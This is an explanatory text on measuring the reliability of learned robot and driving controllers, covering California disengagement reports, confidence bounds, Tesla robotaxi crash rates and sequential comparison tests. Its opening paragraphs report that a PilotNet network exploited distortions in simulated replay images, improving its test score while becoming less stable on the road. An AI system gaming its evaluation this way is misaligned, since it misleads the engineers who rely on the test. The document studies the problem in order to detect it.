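For a controller that uses camera images, the replay must also shift the recorded images to show the road from positions the real car never occupied. In 2019, the PilotNet team saw the distance between failures keep rising in the simulator while the car became less stable on the road. Bojarski and colleagues discovered that the network was using distortions in the shifted images to follow the recorded human's path.

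To measure the problem, they recorded the same highway twice, with a human driving near the left edge of the lane and then near the right. A network that relied on the road should have followed the same path in both replays. Networks trained to copy human paths often shifted sideways by more than half the distance between the human's two paths. For networks trained to follow marked lane centres instead, the shift was below 5% of that distance, and those networks drove very well on the road.

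Replays are useful for testing new versions of a controller on situations that led to an intervention. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) rebuilds scenes from real takeovers held out of training, then lets different driving models control the car in them. Like other sets of hard cases, these scenes can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail on the road.

### California's disengagement reports

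From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, or occasions when the self-driving system was switched off. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited these to detected failures of the technology and cases where safety required someone to take control. Companies had to report the cause, the type of road, who initiated the disengagement, and each vehicle's monthly test mileage.

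Journalists used the reports to compare companies. The Robot Report, for example, called Cruise a "distant second" to Waymo and reported that Cruise had 105 disengagements, or one every 1,214 miles. Such comparisons were tempting because little other data was public.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that companies used different vehicles, routes and testing strategies. For its early report, Google drove mostly in suburbs around Mountain View. A company that sought out difficult streets would probably have recorded more disengagements and learned more from them.

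Companies also counted disengagements differently. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some left out driver disengagements that they later considered unnecessary. The threshold at which the software disengaged itself could also change. The lowest rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles, but another company's counting rule might have given a different rate for the same drives.

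*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports and found that many of the written explanations were ambiguous. It also studied videos of test drives, in which an observer could judge how serious a mistake was by imagining what would have happened without the disengagement. This method has the same weakness as a simulated replay, except that it relies on a person's judgement instead of a simulator.

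The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states and in commercial operation under a deployment permit. A company's disengagement rate can therefore rise when it moves its most reliable service from testing to deployment, even if its cars are as reliable as before.

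California dropped disengagement reporting in the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. That is a broader range of interventions than the old regulation's definition covered, which suggests that companies could reasonably have disagreed about what to report.

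Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with a safety driver must now report each time the driver takes over in response to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report these events even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

Companies must also report test mileage, collisions, and hard braking by the self-driving system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Hard braking means braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slowing the car by at least 3 m/s. Driverless test cars have no safety driver to take over, so companies must instead report when these cars become immobilised. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

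The new rules remove some of the old ambiguity, but companies still have to decide whether a takeover was a response to a system failure, which may be difficult with a learned controller. If every sensor and computer works normally but the network misjudges a gap in traffic, one company might call this a failure and another might not. Hard braking is easier to define because it depends on measured speed, though a cautious car may brake hard more often than a reckless one. Companies must also give coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, which should help analysts see whether several failures happened at the same junction.

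### Using the trend within one programme

Many of these objections are weaker when a team compares successive versions of its own controller. If the cars, routes, drivers and intervention rule stay the same, a cautious driver will inflate the count for both versions. A large, sustained fall in the count is then good evidence that the controller improved, even if nobody knows how many interventions prevented a crash.

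PilotNet's improvement from 10 km to 500 km between failures is too large for a slight change in the drivers' caution to explain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes promising year-on-year improvement in the California reports, but changes in companies' reporting practices could account for some of it.

A short fixed route makes conditions easier to keep the same. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a steering network on a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The street has no intersections or pedestrian crossings, so runs differ less. However, a controller that needs an intervention every 10 km on average would complete about 96% of such runs without one. A team would need to repeat the route many times to measure an improvement, and could still learn little about intersections.

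Even if the team keeps the same drivers, they may also wait longer before taking over as they come to trust the car, and the distance between interventions will then grow without any change in the software. Blinding the drivers helps when a team tests two versions in the same period, but it can't prevent a gradual change that affects both.

Retesting an old version can reveal such a change. Tampuu and colleagues did something similar when they repeated a drive with one lidar network on another day to check that conditions were comparable. The network needed two interventions on the first drive and none on the second, a difference small enough to be luck. The check is much more informative with more driving. Suppose version A needs 200 interventions over 10,000 km in January, and version B needs 100 over the same routes in June. If version A needs only 120 when the team retests it in June,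 most of the apparent improvement came from changes in the drivers, the traffic or the weather.

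## Calculating what a failure count supports

If a team observes k failures in n trials, the natural estimate of the failure probability is k/n, but after a small test the true value could easily be several times higher. An upper confidence bound shows how much higher it could plausibly be, and it is simplest to calculate when there were no failures.

### Tests without a failure

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

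(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A controller with a failure probability above the bound p would complete all n trials without failure less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
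|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rule of three always errs on the cautious side, and from about 20 trials it is accurate enough for planning. To halve the bound, a team has to double the number of trials.

### How many trials a claim needs

To plan a test, a team can solve the formula for the number of trials. Supporting a failure probability of at most p requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials, rounded up, with no failures. For p = 1%, that is 299 trials. If the team wants to allow for one failure, it needs 473.

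| Claimed limit on the failure probability | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A claim of one in a million would take about three million clean trials, so claims like that need other kinds of evidence.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good controllers. A controller that fails in 0.5% of trials, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even one that fails in 0.1% of trials would be rejected about a quarter of the time. If the test instead runs 473 trials and allows one failure, the 0.1% controller passes 92% of the time, so the extra trials may be worthwhile.

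The team must choose the allowed number of failures before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 473, hoping for no more. A controller that fails exactly 1% of the time now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Eight gallbladder procedures

In *SRT-H*, which received wide attention, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot controller to carry out the phase of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. A high-level network processes camera images and issues instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a low-level network turns each instruction into instrument movements. The robot was tested on eight pig gallbladders and completed the phase on all of them without human intervention.

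Some features of the design help in estimating a failure probability. Each trial used a different gallbladder, so the eight results reflect some of the natural variation in anatomy. Each trial also covered a whole phase rather than a single movement, and the robot had to recover from its own mistakes for the trial to count.

Eight successes in eight independent procedures give a 95% upper confidence bound of 31% on the failure probability. This is strong evidence against a controller that fails half the time, which would succeed in all eight procedures with a probability of only one in 256. But a controller that fails in one procedure out of 12 would have a perfect record about half the time. To support a failure probability of at most one in 200 at the same confidence level, the researchers would need 598 procedures without a failure.

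Each procedure consisted of 17 tasks, so the eight successful procedures can also be counted as 136 successful tasks. Counting tasks gives a lower percentage but adds no evidence about whole procedures. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, 136 successes would give an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But a procedure fails if any of its 17 tasks fails, and at a rate of 2.2% per task, 31% of procedures would fail.

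The bound also applies only to organs outside the body. These don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and the test did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver. The experiment is impressive because it shows that a learned controller can do such a long and delicate task, but it gives little evidence of how often the controller would fail in an operating theatre.

### The exact bound when some trials fail

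When there are failures, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. The upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. With k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one for a clean record.

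Suppose a robot arm fails in two of 50 trials. If its true failure probability were 10%, the chance of two or fewer failures would be 0.5% + 2.9% + 7.8% = 11.2%, so 10% is still plausible. That chance falls to 5.1% at a failure probability of 12%, and to 1.4% at 15%. It equals 5% at 12.1%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. The true failure probability could therefore be about three times the observed 4%. For k failures in n trials, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives this bound, provided that at least one trial succeeded.

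This is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters for safety. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk at each end. For two failures in 50 trials, that interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. Testers need to state which kind they are reporting, because for 20 trials with no failures the one-sided bound is 14% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 17%.

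### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Introductory courses usually teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution:

k/n ± 1.96 × √((k/n) × (1 − k/n) / n).

With no failures, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% even after a single trial. With one failure in 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A negative failure probability is impossible, and the upper end is far too low, since the exact interval is 0.1% to 24.9%.

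The normal interval formula fails because it calculates the uncertainty as if the observed failure rate were the true failure probability. A controller that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 trials without failing. Whenever that happens, the interval excludes the true value, so a nominally 95% interval is wrong more than a third of the time.

The Wilson interval repairs this by calculating the uncertainty at each candidate value of p instead. It includes every p for which

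|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For one failure in 20, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.9% to 23.6%, close to the exact interval. The liquid drone network that succeeded in 36 of 40 flights over a lawn has a Wilson interval of 77% to 96% for its success rate and an exact interval of 76% to 97%. Wilson intervals are slightly narrower because they contain the true rate in about 95% of repetitions when averaged over possible true rates, while exact intervals contain it in at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

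The Wilson method is usually the better choice for describing typical performance, but its upper bound can be too low for a safety claim. With 20 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 11.9%, but a controller that fails 12% of the time would complete 20 trials without a failure 7.8% of the time, which exceeds the stated 5% error limit. The exact bound of 13.9% keeps the error within that limit.

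### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure probability seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. A beta prior makes the arithmetic easy. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k failures in n trials the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The numbers a and b act roughly like counts of failures and successes from an imaginary earlier test.

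A Bayesian analysis has the advantage of giving a direct statement about the controller being tested. If 95% of the updated distribution lies below 10%, the team can say that, given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 10%. A confidence bound doesn't allow that statement. The disadvantage is that the prior can determine the answer when the test is small.

| Method | 95% upper limit after 10 clean trials | After 300 clean trials |
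|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, no prior | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 23.8% | 0.99% |
| Optimistic prior, Beta(1, 19) | 9.8% | 0.93% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 17.1% | 0.64% |

The uniform prior treats every failure probability as equally plausible. The optimistic prior has a mean failure probability of 5% and is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 18 clean trials. Those imaginary trials cut the limit by more than half after ten real trials, but by only 0.06 percentage points after 300.

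The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives more weight to values near 0% and 100%. After 300 trials without a failure, it still gives a limit about a third lower than the uniform prior does, although the difference is only 0.35 percentage points. The prior's shape near zero still affects the limit because data with no failures can't show how small the failure probability is. The choice of prior therefore matters even after 300 trials if a claim depends on the difference between 0.6% and 1%.

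A Bayesian interval is therefore most useful when a team has earlier evidence to put into the prior and can defend the weight it gives that evidence. Otherwise, the team should publish the limits under several priors or use the exact bound.

### Events per mile and Tesla's robotaxis

For a fleet of cars, crashes are counted over the distance driven rather than over separate trials. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, where μ is the expected number over the whole distance. When k crashes are observed, the lower end of the exact 95% interval for μ is the value at which the chance of k or more crashes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by the distance gives the interval for the crash rate.

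With no crashes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes, μ, satisfies e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ is about 3.0. This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of trials.

Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists nine crashes that Tesla reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, for its robotaxis in Austin between July and November 2025. Electrek read from a chart in Tesla's earnings report that the robotaxis had driven about 500,000 miles, which gives one crash every 56,000 miles. For nine events, the interval for μ is 4.1 to 17.1, so the data are consistent with rates from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 122,000.

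The interval accounts only for random variation in the number of crashes, not for uncertainty about the distance driven. Fortune (2026) puts that distance at about 700,000 paid miles through November, which would change the estimate to one crash every 78,000 miles, with an interval of 41,000 to 170,000 miles.

The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about which crashes to count. The nine crashes include a collision with a cyclist, an animal struck at 27 mph and a bump while reversing at 6 mph. Tesla had redacted the descriptions, so outsiders couldn't tell which crashes the car had caused. If it had caused five of them, the interval would be one such crash every 43,000 to 308,000 miles.

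Every car also had a safety monitor on board who could intervene. Boshouwers points out in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that the monitors presumably prevented some accidents. The rate therefore describes the controller and the monitor together, and the controller alone may well have crashed more often.

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* puts the total at 14 by early 2026. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) puts the distance at roughly 800,000 miles. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September.

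| Period | Crashes | Miles (approximate) | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2025, monitor aboard | 9 | 500,000 | 56,000 | 29,000–122,000 |
| Same period, higher mileage figure | 9 | 700,000 | 78,000 | 41,000–170,000 |
| July 2025–January 2026, monitor aboard | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| January–September 2026, driverless | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |

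The intervals overlap heavily, so these figures don't show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous without monitors. The driverless crash rate per mile probably didn't rise, although Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla reported a driverless total of just over 380,000 miles on its July 22 earnings call, so about four fifths of the 2 million miles came afterwards, along with 15 to 18 of the 24 crashes.

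A remote operator was steering in three of the driverless crashes. Leaving them out gives one crash every 95,000 miles, with an interval of 62,000 to 154,000 miles. That may be fair for a claim about collisions caused by the controller. However, Motorhead reports that in four of the five remote-operator crashes since 2025, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over, so those four would still be failures under a rule that required the car to finish its trip.

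Electrek estimates that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including crashes they don't report to the police. Every interval in the table corresponds to more frequent crashes than that. But the two counts may not cover the same events, and a narrower interval wouldn't fix that. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph across 43 robotaxi reports, and many human drivers would never record a contact at that speed.

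*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists four Cybercab crashes without a driver and four under human supervision. Calculating the crash rate in either mode also requires the miles driven in that mode.

On the July call, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in those 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" had a fixed definition, zero incidents would give an upper bound on the rate of one every 127,000 miles. But driverless crashes had been occurring since May, so the zero depends on which ones Tesla judged notable.

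Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes a later, more specific safety report, in which Tesla counted no one injured by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in 3.1 million driverless miles up to October 18. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 airbag collisions and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

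These three zeros differ greatly in strength as evidence. If the cars caused injury collisions at the estimated human rate, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−9.1), or about one in 9,000. For airbag deployments, the chance is 1.7%. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, it is 59%, so cars that hit them as often as human drivers do would probably still have recorded none. Since the upper bound is 3.0 events in each case, the true rate of hitting pedestrians and cyclists could be almost six times the human estimate.

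The injury figure also includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla excluded a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. This is reasonable for judging the controller, but the comparison is valid only if the human estimate is limited in the same way.

### Bounding the whole distribution of performance

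Scoring each run as a success or failure discards information. A drone that misses a tree by 2 cm and one that misses it by 2 metres both count as successes, but an engineer would worry about the first. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use a few dozen runs to bound the whole distribution of a score such as miss distance.

Suppose a team flies a drone 40 times and records its smallest distance from any obstacle on each flight. Let F(x) be the probability that a flight comes within distance x of an obstacle. For each x, the team calculates the share of the 40 flights that came within x and adds a fixed margin, ε. With 95% confidence, F(x) is no higher than this sum at every distance.

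The margin ε depends only on the number of runs, n, and the confidence level. The same ε works for every distribution because stretching or compressing the distance scale changes the distribution's shape but not the order of the flights or the gap between the true and observed shares. For 95% confidence, ε is 0.37 with 10 runs, 0.26 with 20 and 0.19 with 40. A simpler and better-known formula, ε = √(3.0 / (2n)), gives slightly larger margins.

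If two of the 40 flights came within 20 cm of an obstacle, the bound at 20 cm is 5% + 19% = 24%. If ten came within 50 cm, the bound at 50 cm is 44%. Because the bounds hold at all distances together, the team can choose which distances to report after looking at the data. The team can also use the bounds to calculate a worst-case average or median.

This freedom makes the bounds much looser in the part of the distribution that matters most for safety. If the team had fixed the 20 cm limit beforehand and counted failures, the exact bound for two failures in 40 would have been 15% instead of 24%. Even if no flight had come within 10 cm, the whole-distribution bound at that distance would be 19%, compared with 7.2% from the zero-failure formula. A team that knows which distance is dangerous should make it the failure criterion.

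Vincent and colleagues checked their methods on five simulated robot tasks in which they had changed the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task, they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the results of 1,000 further runs. The distribution bounds held 91 to 97 times out of 100, and the bounds on the success rate held 90 to 97 times. Chance alone would produce such a spread around 95.

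For success-or-failure scores, Vincent and colleagues recommend a tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson's. Failures come in whole numbers, so the Clopper–Pearson bound usually errs less often than the permitted 5%. They remove this slack by adding a random number U, between 0 and 1, to the number of successes before calculating the bound.

A real robot tasked with pouring ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when no other red object was present and in only 4 of 50 when there was one. The method gave 95% lower bounds of 64.1% and 3.5% on the success rates. Clopper–Pearson gives 64.0% and 2.8%, so the gain was small.

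After a perfect record, the random number has a much larger effect. The equation for the upper bound on the failure probability becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05 / (1 − U). For eight successes in eight trials, the bound is 31% if U is 0, 25% if U is 0.5, and 8% if U is 0.9. If U is above 0.95, the bound is zero. Over many repetitions, the method is wrong in exactly 5% of cases. But a lucky draw is not a good reason to certify a surgical robot as infallible, and a team could keep drawing until it got one. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is better for safety claims based on few or no failures.

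### Bounds for several conditions at once

A team that tests in five types of weather may want a bound for each. It then has to divide the permitted error equally among the bounds, as GS and colleagues did for their nine noise settings. Under this method, called the Bonferroni correction, each of the five bounds is allowed a 1% chance of error, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

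With m conditions and n clean trials in each, the bound for every condition is

p = 1 − (0.05 / m)^(1/n).

Twenty clean trials in each of five conditions give a bound of 21% per condition, instead of 14% without the correction. Lowering every bound to 5% takes 90 clean trials per condition instead of 59. The correction grows slowly with the number of conditions, so ten conditions need only 104 trials each for the same bound. Testing every condition separately adds more trials than the correction does.

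If the claim is only about the overall failure probability, the team needs no correction. Suppose the five types of weather are equally common in use, and the team runs 20 trials in each without a failure. The 100 trials support an upper bound of 3.0% on the overall failure probability. The controller could still fail much more often in one type of weather, which is why the bound for any single type is much higher.

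The same problem arises when a team tests several controllers and reports the best. Suppose ten versions each fail 14% of the time, and the team gives each one 20 trials. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 40%. If the team picks that version and quotes the uncorrected bound of 13.9%, the claim is false because the version's true failure rate is 14%.

Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, guard against this when they search for a safe series of control commands. They test each candidate in simulated runs that played no part in its design, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound from the number of runs that break a safety limit. They also fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error equally among them, so the final bound holds whichever acceptable candidate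 they choose. With physical trials, a team can achieve the same by choosing a version with one set of trials and testing only that version with a new set.

### What the calculations assume

All the bounds on a failure probability assume that trials are independent. If flights on the same day tend to fail together, the effective number of trials is smaller than the number flown. For example, if 40 flights without a failure over four days carry as much information as 14 independent ones, they support a bound of about 19% instead of 7.2%. The Poisson interval for crashes per mile is likewise too narrow if several crashes share a cause, such as one confusing junction.

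The number of trials must not depend on the results either, unless the team uses a method designed for that. Vincent and colleagues give the example of continuing until there are enough good outcomes. According to the formula, 59 trials without a failure support a 5% limit, but only if the team planned in advance to run 59. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually see 59 clean trials in a row, even with a controller that fails more often than the limit allows. This takes about 5,000 trials on average if the controller fails 10% of the time, and about 390 if it fails exactly 5% of the time.

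The controller must also stay the same across trials. If version A fails in three of 60 trials, and engineers fix the fault and run version B 20 times without a failure, the bound for version B is 14%. Adding version A's 57 successes but not its failures would give a bound of 3.8%, which describes neither version. Tesla's mileage has the same problem because a fleet's software and vehicles can change over a year. Its crash rate is an average over all the versions in use during that time and may not describe the current one.

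Finally, the trials must cover the conditions in the claim. Suppose a team drives 300 trips in daylight without a failure, but 10% of real trips are at night. The daylight bound is 1%. The failure probability at night could be as high as 100%, because the data don't limit it, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. More daylight trips could never bring this below 10%, but 30 night trips without a failure would lower it to about 2%, even after correcting for using two bounds.

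## Comparing two controllers and deciding when to stop testing

A team choosing between two controllers, such as the current version and a proposed replacement, needs to know which one fails less often, but not how often each one fails. If the difference is large, a few trials can be enough. When one controller succeeds in 90% of trials and the other in 50%, about 20 trials of each will usually show which is better. That is far fewer than the 299 failure-free trials needed to support a claim that a controller's failure rate is below 1%.

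### Three comparisons from the drone study

In their 2023 drone study, Chahine and colleagues flew the liquid CfC network and the standard LSTM network equally often in each test, so a reader can compare the raw counts.

| Test | CfC successes | LSTM successes | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 36 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 27.5 (9 to 44) | 0.008 |
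| Training woods | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 2.5 (−14 to 19) | 1.0 |
| Range test, 30 m | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 (−11 to 51) | 0.47 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both networks had the same success rate. Fisher's exact test calculates it from the total number of failures. On the lawn, the two networks together failed 19 times in 80 flights. If they were equally good, the 19 failures would be split between them by chance, and the CfC network would have four or fewer in 0.38% of cases. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the LSTM's favour gives 0.75%. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

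The lawn result is good evidence that this CfC network was better there, provided the flights were independent. If the networks flew on different days, and correlation within each day made 40 flights only as informative as 14 independent ones, the comparison would be roughly 13 of 14 against 9 of 14, with a p-value of 0.16.

The result in the training woods gives no sign of a difference, but it doesn't show that the networks are equally good. The CfC network could plausibly be 19 points better or 14 points worse.

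At 30 metres, the CfC network succeeded twice and the LSTM failed all ten trials, but two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time. The CfC network can sometimes reach a target from that distance, and the LSTM might also be able to. The result at 20 metres, nine successes against none, is much stronger evidence of a difference in range (p = 0.0001).

Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a test of the difference. On the lawn, the exact intervals for the two success rates, 76–97% and 46–77%, overlap slightly even though the test shows a clear difference.

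### How many trials a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80% and a 5% significance threshold, the number of trials needed for each controller is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the normal-distribution values for the 5% threshold and the 80% power.

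| True success rates | Trials per controller |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 60% and 70% | 354 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,316 |

Exact tests need somewhat more trials, especially in the top row. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

The last row matters most for safety. A controller that succeeds 99% of the time fails half as often as one that succeeds 98% of the time, but in 50 trials of each, a team would expect about 0.5 failures from the first and 1 from the second. Ranking the two takes about 4,600 trials in total, while about 1,000 trials of the better one would give a team an 80% chance of supporting a claim that it fails at most 2% of the time. When controllers are reliable and similar, ranking them takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of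 one.

With 50 trials of each controller, a team can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 76% one, but not a much smaller difference. The Toyota Research Institute team notes on its project page that the interval for a success rate estimated from 50 runs is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide.

### Why checking the results repeatedly causes false positives

Testing for significance after every few trials and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 5% raises the chance of a false winner above 5%. Suppose a team compares two equally good controllers after 20 trials each. It will find a false winner about 5% of the time. If it finds none, it runs 20 more trials of each and tests all the data again. The second test adds about 3.3 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

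If a team checks for a significant difference at five equally spaced points during testing, the chance of wrongly declaring one of two identical controllers better is about 14%. The chance rises to 19% with ten checks and 25% with twenty. A team that kept testing and checking indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference even though none exists.

One remedy is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the planned looks at the data. With 100 looks, a result would need a p-value of 0.05% or lower to count as significant at any one of them. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data. A sequential test accounts for this overlap, so the team can check the results after every trial without exceeding the permitted error rate.

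### A sequential test for successes and failures

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present a sequential test called STEP. Its null hypothesis is that the new controller's success rate is no higher than the baseline's. The test works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, the team chooses the permitted chance of a false positive and the maximum number of trials per controller.
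2. It runs one trial of each controller.
3. It looks up both success counts in a table that a computer has calculated in advance. The table indicates whether to declare the new controller better, declare the baseline better, or continue.
4. The team repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a decision or the maximum. If it reaches the maximum first, it draws no conclusion.

The table spreads the permitted error evenly over the test, so with a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 pairs of trials, another 0.1% becomes available after each pair. Suppose the new controller succeeds every time and the baseline fails every time. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be at most (1/4)ⁿ after n pairs. This bound is 1.6% after three pairs, above the 0.3% available by then, and 0.39% after four, just below the 0.4% available. A simple version of the rule could therefore stop after four pairs but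 not after three.

The full calculation covers every possible pair of success counts. Error is hardest to control when the controllers are equally good, so the program uses about 100 success rates that both might share. For each rate, it calculates the probability of every pair, allowing for tests that would already have stopped. It then marks for stopping as many pairs as it can without exceeding the available error.

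Snyder and colleagues checked the error rate on simulated pairs of equally good controllers. STEP stayed within the 5% limit, while an ordinary test applied after every trial exceeded it. They also applied STEP to results from real and simulated robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per controller or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
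| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59%, 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68%, 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Simulated spoon task | 8.4%, 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Simulated eggplant task | 40%, 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Simulated cube stacking | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges for the towel and the spill come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 added only four or five trials, so a team can plan for a difficult comparison without running many extra trials if it turns out to be easy.

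The towel comparison tested two versions of a controller from the same training run. The later version's error on held-out recordings was only 16% lower, but its success rate was 36 percentage points higher. However, the researchers repeated each of five starting arrangements ten times, so the 50 trials may provide less information than 50 independent ones.

In the carrot trials, OpenVLA, a controller built on a large language model, finished eight points ahead of Octo, another general-purpose controller. But each had led at some point during the trials, and STEP correctly reached no decision. The researchers estimated that if the observed rates were the true ones, even an ideal test would need about 500 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

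A smaller version of Octo outperformed a larger one on all three simulated tasks. Across the tasks, STEP needed 392 trials of each version, 29% to 32% fewer than two existing sequential methods, which needed 554 and 578. The fixed plan needed 1,500.

A valid test can still compare the wrong things. In an earlier version of the carrot experiment, a fault kept the controllers' rotation commands from reaching the arm. STEP's error limit still held, but any result would have applied only to the two controllers as impaired by the fault.

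### Using the same starting states for both controllers

Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, note that robots operate in a changing world, while much machine-learning research uses fixed datasets. Testing both controllers in one session limits the effect of such changes, and starting them from the same states also removes differences in difficulty.

Suppose a team runs two controllers once from each of 40 starting states. Controller A succeeds in 30 trials and controller B in 22. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing of trials by starting state, gives a p-value of 0.10. Suppose also that A alone succeeded in nine pairs and B alone in one. The other 30 pairs, in which both succeeded or both failed, don't help rank the controllers. If the controllers were equally good, each of the ten remaining pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split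 at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur 2.1% of the time.

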